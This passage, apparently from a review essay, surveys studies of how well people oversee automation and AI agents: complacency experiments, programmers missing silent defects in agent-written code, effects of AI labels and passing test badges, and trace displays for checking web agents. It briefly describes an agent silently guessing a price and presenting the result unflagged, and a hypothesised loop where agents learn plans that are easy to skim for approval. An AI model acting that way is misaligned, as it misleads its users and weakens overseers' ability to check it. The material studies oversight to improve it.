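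But the same calculation can also be used to answer Moray. Catching each fault takes 30 looks when the automation misses two per block, and about nine when it misses seven. With alternating reliability, the automation misses 4.5 faults per block on average, and catching each one takes about 13 looks. Participants in that group caught more than 80% of them, so they apparently thought a fault was worth 13 looks. Those with constant low reliability needed fewer looks per fault, yet they caught a smaller share. This looks more like a failure to adjust than a good strategy. The evidence is weak, because the subgroup was small and nobody told participants how often the automation would fail.

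Recording what people look at answers Moray's objection better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the information participants opened with the information they needed to verify an aid's diagnosis. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Comparing the two provides the standard Moray demanded, although information needed for certainty may not be worth the time it takes to check. Later definitions of complacency also include a standard. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring below the best or normative rate in a way that leads to failures, but it notes that researchers often still measure only missed or late detections.

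### What the interfaces had in common

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about interface design, because all the participants saw much the same display. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how reliable the automation was and how many tasks people had. They kept the position and size of the gauges the same, and every participant had the green light, which showed "OK" exactly when the automation had missed a fault. The visual search studies mainly varied how common the targets were. Caruso and colleagues compared image types and time limits across studies, and neither reliably changed the shift in c.

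Two of the experiments in Gawron's review changed the interface. One compared the two kinds of diagnostic support. In the other, Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot failures during simulated landings. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only five of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. A caution light reduced misses. This is good evidence that visible failures are easier to catch, but a warning light needs another system that can detect the failure, and no such system exists for a silent defect.

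### From gauges to AI output

None of the participants in these experiments read code or checked an agent's reasoning. They had ten seconds to check the gauges, while code reviewers can take their time. Looking more would have solved most of the problem in the flight task, because a shifted pointer is easy to recognise once you look at it. It solves less of the problem in code review, where a reviewer can look straight at `subtotal` and see nothing wrong.

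The competing tasks carry over better. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that a person using an agent pursues their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. This resembles the condition in which complacency appeared. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which is much like relying on the green light.

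Their main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use AI heavily get less practice in the judgement that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. To prevent this, they want developers and employers to combine deliberate friction and other interface changes with breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI.

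The older experiments support only part of this argument, because they show that attention drifts within an hour or so but not that skill decays. In the flight task, the constant group's detection began to recover soon after the automation stopped working, which suggests that people had been attending to other things rather than losing the ability. Mitchell and colleagues rely on newer studies and users' own reports as evidence of lasting harm. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but that falls far short of showing that they would miss more bugs.

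Mitchell and colleagues dispute the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and people have to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for anyone to get used to them. This second argument is weaker than the first, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice doesn't remove complacency even when the automation stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say they can't make up for long sessions or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

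Moray's objection challenges their position more seriously than any of these. Suppose an agent improves from 100 flawed changes in every 1,000 to ten, and reviewers relax and catch only 50% of the flaws instead of 80%. The number of flaws they miss still falls from 20 to five. Total harm would rise only if each missed flaw did more than four times as much harm as before. That could happen if the agent stops making small mistakes while the company using it gives it access to payments, customer records or the power to delete files.

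## Do people notice when AI-written code is wrong but looks right?

To find a silent defect, a reviewer usually has to think of a case where the code would give a wrong answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often programmers manage this when an agent wrote the code.

### An agent that was sometimes wrong

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked an AI system's work at first and then decided, "I can offload this". Another began to check again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers therefore designed an experiment to compare defects that cause a visible failure with defects that don't.

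In the experiment, 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They had a brief with the requirements and an example, a code editor, a chat with the agent, and a panel for running the code on their own inputs. Before submitting the code, they had to run "pre-merge checks", automatic tests that it had to pass. Participants saw whether the code passed but not what the checks tested. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

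In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect and passed the checks. In the remaining two, the code had a blatant defect, such as returning an empty result, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their solutions had done, and then did the other three.

Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The reported figures imply that six people fixed both of their silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects in their tasks, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

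### The missing refund

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed, using a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds too. Its main loop might have looked like this:

```
for entry in charges:
    if entry.status == "approved":
        totals[entry.member] += entry.amount
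    elif entry.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
        continue
```

The code is tidy and mentions all three kinds of entry, so a quick reader may conclude that it handles them all. Most tests would support that conclusion:

| Test input | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A charge of 30 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A charge of 30 and a refund of 30 | 0 | 30 |

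Only the last test exposes the defect. Rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it. Even someone who suspects a problem with unusual entries could test a cancellation, get the right answer and stop there.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 cases, using recordings of their messages, test runs and edits.

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
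|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required pre-merge checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Once participants had produced revealing evidence, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases (74%). In two more cases, they fixed it without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. Most of the 43 failures came from not knowing what to test. In 29 of them, the participant did only the required check or something equally general, and in five, the participant tested a plausible but irrelevant risk. Of the remaining nine participants, five had the wrong output in front of them but didn't realise what it meant, and four saw the problem but failed to fix it.

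The billing defect was the easiest of the six to find, and the other tasks had very different results:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
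| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |

The hardest defect to notice was a `<=` that should have been `<`, similar to the comparison sign in the shop's code. Because rates for the six defects ranged from 8% to 75%, the overall rate of 39% is a poor estimate for silent defects in general. A different set of six could easily have produced 20% or 60%.

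### Confidence and time

When participants handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases (34 of 43). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.3 versus 4.1 in the first round).

This is partly because of when the researchers asked participants to rate their confidence. Participants could keep working until they were satisfied, so those with doubts had a reason to continue before giving a rating. Defects were also probably far more common than participants were used to, since half of the solutions that passed the checks at the first attempt were wrong. Someone who is right to trust passing code at work might give the same rating in the laboratory and look badly overconfident. Still, the ratings hardly differ between good and bad code, so a team can't use them to decide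 which changes need a second reviewer.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point and raises an error if it isn't. For a function that finds two numbers close together in a list, one AI-written assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it would wrongly raise an error when the close pair was 5 and 5. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both.

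Unlike the results from Dissanayake and colleagues, these include a false alarm rate. Participants flagged 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, so they were only a little better than guessing (d' of about 0.6) and somewhat reluctant to object (c of about 0.3). AI-written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

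Time spent on a task distinguished found defects from missed ones much better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra five minutes may largely be a result of noticing the defect, because the reported times include fixing it and testing the new version. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others find it. Nor did more time consistently mean more defects found across tasks, since participants were both fastest and most successful on the billing task. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to compare how long people looked before they first noticed something wrong.

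The same problem affects participants' ratings of their own thoroughness. The ratings were higher for fixed defects (4.1) than for missed ones (3.5), but participants gave them at the end, so catching a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often revealed the defect and they interpreted the results better. Between the rounds, they had seen which of their solutions were wrong. One said that this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the interface may also have helped, and there was no comparison group that didn't see which of its solutions were wrong. Real teams rarely find out so quickly which defects they missed.

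A failed check had a less certain effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that one success undid this, though they call the evidence preliminary because the second group had only six people.

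Another reason for doubt is that 9% is well below the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, when participants fixed 14 of 36 (39%). If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. For a correct task to explain the lower rate, it would have to make people less careful than they were before any failure. This is possible, but harder tasks or chance could also explain it. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty and still found a difference, but they had to estimate difficulty from about 12 attempts per task.

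The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. Its overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure is 40%, or 14 of 35, but the two groups total only 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate becomes 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant in an ordinary exact test (p ≈ 0.14).

### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

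Labelling AI-written code might be a simple way to make people more careful. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. Humans had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference in how they read it could not come from the code itself.

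Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about five seconds to an average viewing time of 15 seconds for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. The label made little difference for very short or simple code. Participants' eyes jumped the same distance between resting points whether or not the code was labelled, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

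That conclusion assumes that short jumps indicate a thorough review. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length but may understand the code better. The researchers had planted faults in the files and could have settled the question by measuring how many people found them, but they chose not to.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. In one function, a comment described a conversion to Fahrenheit, while the prompt had asked for kelvin. Participants may therefore have spent some of the additional time using the information in the prompt, and an "AI-generated" label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

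Labels can also change which code people prefer. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Of these 125 participants, 93 gave valid responses. Participants read about four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. For each, they chose between two patches, knowing that both had passed the relevant tests. The researchers then falsely told them that a human had written one patch and an AI model the other, and let them change their choices. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

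| Claimed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| AI model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Overall, participants abandoned 17.2% of their choices when they believed AI had written the chosen patch and 6.5% when they believed a human had. The professionals showed no such bias, but with only 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their two rates is roughly ±13 percentage points, so they could have been as biased as the students.

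This experiment can't show whether reviewers catch errors, because the researchers had checked that all the patches worked. A reviewer who rejects AI code because of its label will reject sound code as readily as flawed code, which shifts the criterion without improving d'. Students mentioned security in 49% of the explanations they gave for their first choices, while professionals did so in only 27%. The professionals more often mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because the patches had passed tests.

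Labels had a similarly limited effect in *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), where 37 students reviewed patches labelled as urgent or not, and as written by a senior or junior developer. The labels changed how the students divided their attention, but not whether they accepted the patches.

### What practitioners say about plausible code

Many developers believe that AI has made errors harder to see. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they now encountered subtly incorrect code in pull requests more often than before AI tools, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described a fix to an email program that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix. These are developers' impressions, and someone who reviews more code will encounter more subtle errors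 even if the error rate stays the same.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to analyse a sample of blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory from them. They propose that a polished appearance leads reviewers to read code less closely. In the words of one source, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also propose that reviewers of AI code often can't find out what the author intended, because no person ever decided why the code should work that way. They present both claims as ideas for others to test.

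The results on silent defects fit the first claim but don't confirm it, because every participant saw equally tidy code. A test would need the same defect in both polished and clumsy code. One source's version of the second claim, "You can't meaningfully review code you didn't write and don't understand", goes too far. Reviewers have always read code they didn't write, though they may no longer be able to ask someone about it. Newman and colleagues found that 56% of developers said they spent more effort verifying that a change addressed the right problem, while 15% disagreed. But 31% said missing reasoning prevented an effective review more often than before, and 33% said less often.

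Participants in the billing task had given the agent the job themselves and could open the full requirements with one click, so a lack of information about what the code was meant to do can't explain their failures. Reviewers who receive an agent's pull request from a colleague may have neither advantage, so they could do worse. But they haven't just watched the agent complete the task successfully, and they may have more reason to be sceptical.

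### What a passing test badge means

Review tools usually reduce the results of automatic tests to a green or red badge. One participant in the silent-defect experiment said of the tests and pre-merge checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Relaxing after a pass is partly reasonable. Suppose that 10% of changes have a defect in behaviour that the tests cover, another 10% have a defect in behaviour that they don't, and the tests catch every defect of the first kind. Before the tests, 20% of changes are flawed. Among those that pass, about 11% are (10 out of 90). A pass therefore almost halves the risk, but every remaining defect is silent, and the chance of a defect in untested behaviour hasn't fallen.

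The experiment doesn't show how much the badge reduced checking, because every silent defect came with a green badge. Comparing these with the visible failures doesn't isolate the badge's effect either, because the visible defects were cruder, a comment explained them, and participants couldn't hand over the code until it passed. A direct test would give two groups code with the same silent defect and show one group a green badge and the other no test results.

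Other evidence is indirect. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) reports that participation in code reviews was related to whether the previous automated build had passed, and suggests that passing gave reviewers more confidence. But participation doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read, and the kind of change could affect both participation and whether the build passed. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. This could be a good strategy if they examined what the tests covered.

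Reviewers may seldom read tests critically. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, found that 74% of reviewers' initial focus was on production code rather than tests. Running the tests automatically did not change this, and reviewers who did comment on tests tended to discuss formatting and names. Code can therefore pass tests that nobody has read critically. Practitioners recognise the problem, at least in principle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they wanted AI-written pull requests to come with evidence beyond passing automatic tests, though they may act differently under time pressure.

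### Where the interface could have shown the defect

A diff could not have exposed the missing refund, because the agent's function was entirely new. The pre-merge checks were a better place. Instead of one result, they could have listed the requirements in the brief and marked which ones they tested:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Add approved charges | Passed |
| Ignore cancelled charges | Passed |
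| Subtract refunds | Not tested |

To produce this list, a tool has to match tests to requirements, but it doesn't have to detect that the code is wrong. The list would have shown participants what to test next, the step where most of them went wrong. The panel for running code could then have offered an input with a charge and an equal refund, leaving the participant to say what the total should be. Asking for the expected total before showing the output might also help people who saw a wrong output but didn't recognise it.

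If such a display had produced revealing evidence in all 71 cases, and participants had used that evidence as well as they did in the 35 cases where they produced it themselves, they would have fixed about 53 defects instead of 28. This is a rough upper estimate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who devise the right test already understand what they are looking for. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend showing what passing checks establish and which requirements they leave untested, but they did not try this.

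The list would also have to be correct. If the agent that misread "refund" also wrote the tests, it might test that refunds leave the total unchanged and mark the requirement as passed. The results from Kaufman and Murali suggest that such a wrong explanation could leave reviewers more confident than no explanation. A safer display would let reviewers open each "Passed" to see the test's input and result together, in this case a charge of 30, a refund of 30 and a total of 30.

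## Which displays help people find errors in an agent's work?

A coding tool can put a test's input and result beside each requirement, but when an agent has searched the web for an answer, there is usually no test to show. The user gets the answer and a trace, which can include dozens of actions and screenshots. Designers have tried to make traces easier to check by summarising them, linking claims to evidence, or highlighting doubtful parts.

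*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested several such designs in three studies, mostly run by Microsoft researchers. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that controls a browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

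### A guessed price in an ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they did other work while waiting for an agent. Magentic-UI showed them the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and visited four times a year.

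Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. Most commonly, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. Those three didn't reach the correct answer either, so the count of ten measures how often the person and the agent failed together, not how often people overlooked an error.

The guess is easy to miss. Suppose a day ticket costs 40 dollars for each of the two adults and 30 for the older child, the toddler gets in free, and the family's passes cost 250. Four visits then cost 440 dollars, so the passes save 190. If the agent guesses that the child's ticket costs 20 dollars, it reports a saving of 150. That figure looks plausible, the arithmetic is right, and a careful person might take each step in the trace. Several participants looked into the trace only when something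 in the result seemed wrong, and a saving of 150 dollars would give them no reason to look.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the aquarium ticket price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. It may have chosen the easier option on each site, since the museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

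### A flowchart, cited text and a checklist

In the second study, participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to annotated screenshots. Participants could still open the full trace. With the invented prices, the summaries of the aquarium task might look like this:

| Design | What the person sees | Where the guessed price is |
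|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Boxes joined by arrows: open the aquarium's site, find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare totals | Inside "find ticket prices" |
| Citation | "Four visits cost $400 and passes cost $250, so the family saves $150", with underlined phrases that open screenshots | Behind "four visits cost $400" |
| Specification | Requirements to tick off ("includes all four family members", "four visits") and a list of assumptions ("not Washington residents", "child's ticket costs $20") | Among the assumptions, if the summary lists it, or behind a tick |

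The specification worked best on wrong answers but took the longest. The paper reports percentages, which imply these counts:

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

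People using the specification caught errors more often without raising more false alarms, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of everything. But each design had its own three questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the gap. Even without that problem, the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14).

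It's also unclear whether the checklist itself helped. Participants found it hard to follow what the agent had done from the specification alone, and they consulted the original trace eight times when using it, versus four with the flowchart and two with the citations. The specification may have helped because it was incomplete, so people went back to the trace. Extra time can't fully explain the result, though, because people spent longer on wrong answers with the flowchart than with the citations but caught fewer of them.

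Summaries that focus on the process may lead people to accept a wrong answer because the agent's approach seems reasonable. Six participants gave this reason, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible plan is good evidence that the agent didn't leave out a step, but not that it carried out each step properly. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. But the aquarium flowchart would look the same whether the agent had read the child's price or made it up.

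Other participants were reassured by the mere presence of supporting evidence, or opened only some of the screenshots. On average, they liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each supported checking, the full trace came first, so they seem to have recognised that they needed the detail they disliked reading.

### The combined interface

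For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

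| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

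The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

These results are imprecise. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the true detection rates could differ by almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The interval for the difference in time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both intervals also treat the judgements as independent, although the same 12 people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

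The rise in confidence is still worrying because the design could plausibly cause it. The researchers based the green ticks on the agent's own trace, so the interface showed a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. In that case, a tick beside "includes all four family members" would look like the result of a check but only repeat the agent's mistake. One participant said that the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to false confidence, but they didn't test the interface without them.

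Ticks also can't show what the agent failed to look for. Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, and some wondered whether it had missed better sources. Many checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked errors elsewhere.

### Faster checking with other trace viewers

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 traces of web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, also called HANSEL, uses an AI model to pick out the relevant pages, reopens them as live web pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the evidence in red. If an agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

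Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and for each submitted the answer they believed was correct. They used HANSEL for four and a standard display with source links for the other four. They could view the full trace in both.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Kept a right answer | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
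| Average time when successful | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The improvements in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy wasn't. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. The model is instructed to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans, which shortens the display but could hide a failed search for the child's ticket price.

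Speed improved even more in the test reported in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). The AgentGUI interface shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office and divides its trace into an activity feed, a timeline, files and a command log. Eight people answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. They also got 93% of the questions right with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard, although one very low dashboard score contributed to the gap.

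However, looking up facts is different from finding errors. The quiz covered things like how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what commands it had run, and the questions included where to look. Someone could quickly find the file with the aquarium calculation and still not realise that one price in it was a guess. AgentGUI may help people who already know what to check, but the study didn't test whether it helps them decide what to check.

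Other evaluations didn't count errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses two case studies and 16 interviews to assess the usefulness of a tool that draws a model's reasoning as a diagram and marks likely mistakes. Live views can also be hard to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

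### A diagram that did improve detection

The best evidence that a display can help people find errors comes from school mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions each. Nine had a seeded error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistake in converting units. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays of the same kind of solution:

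| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 s |
| Text in steps, with coloured quantities | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 s |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 s |
| Graph of quantities and operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 s |

All three new displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group averaged, but would still have had to say where each error was. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can't give a reliable false alarm rate. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, but separate comparisons support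 the graph's advantage in accuracy.

The mathematical graph helped students because it showed, next to the original problem, every number and operation they needed to check, so they could redo a suspicious step on the spot. The flowchart of an agent's work did badly because each box stood for an action whose details were somewhere else. A diagram of the aquarium calculation would make it easy to spot that the agent had multiplied by three visits instead of four, but it wouldn't show that 20 dollars was the wrong price.

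This suggests that a diagram helps most when the error is in the diagram. The comparison is rough because the mathematics experiment was much larger and used short problems that its participants knew how to solve.

### Sources and highlighted facts

To find an error like the guessed price, people need evidence from outside the agent's own account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of source links in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers, some of which came with an explanation, three links, or both.

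| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Accepted a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as a reasonable-looking process did in the Magentic-UI study. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases. When people saw an explanation as well as sources, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

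These conditions favoured sources, since the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Three of the wrong answers also had explanations that contradicted them. In one, the claim that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations. A display could therefore help people find errors by placing conflicting figures side by side.

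Highlights that only connect parts of the AI's own answer can make errors harder to find. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a model mark the key facts in a question and show where it uses them in its answer. In a test with 63 students, those who saw the highlights took 47 seconds per answer, while those who saw the same answers without highlights took 62. The students who saw highlights accepted more of the right answers (84% versus 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% versus 72%).

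The students became more reluctant to object (the signal detection criterion, c, rose from about 0.1 to 0.4) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d', fell from about 1.4 to 1.1).

The researchers argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people using highlights would reject about 51 fewer right answers but miss about 17 more wrong ones. Ignoring the time saved, this trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

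### Marking the uncertain parts

Uncertainty highlighting marks the words or steps where the AI system's uncertainty is highest, so that people know where to look first. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested an early version with 30 programmers who worked with AI-written code. They finished faster and made more targeted edits when the tool highlighted the parts that another model predicted a programmer would change.

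A larger experiment had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

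| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| Each word | 57% | 89% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. The diagram of reasoning steps didn't increase agreement, but with it people clicked on links in only 32% of cases, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web less. They may have treated the percentages as a substitute for looking at the evidence. The displays differed in appearance and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects.

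The scores were also a weak guide to errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that a model can be very sure of a false claim. Methods that compare several answers from the same model give their lowest uncertainty to mistakes that the model repeats every time. Readers may also assume that someone has checked the unhighlighted text. If the agent always guessed 20 dollars for the child's ticket, a method that compares answers would leave the price unmarked, and the display would steer people away from the error.

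For this kind of error, showing where a number came from would be more useful than showing the model's confidence. A tool could search the saved pages for the child's ticket price and, if it isn't there, label it "not found on the aquarium's site" instead of giving the requirement a green tick. The tool could do this without having the correct price, and the label would show the user the one figure they have to look up. None of these trials tested such a display.

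## Do approval prompts make people examine what an agent does?

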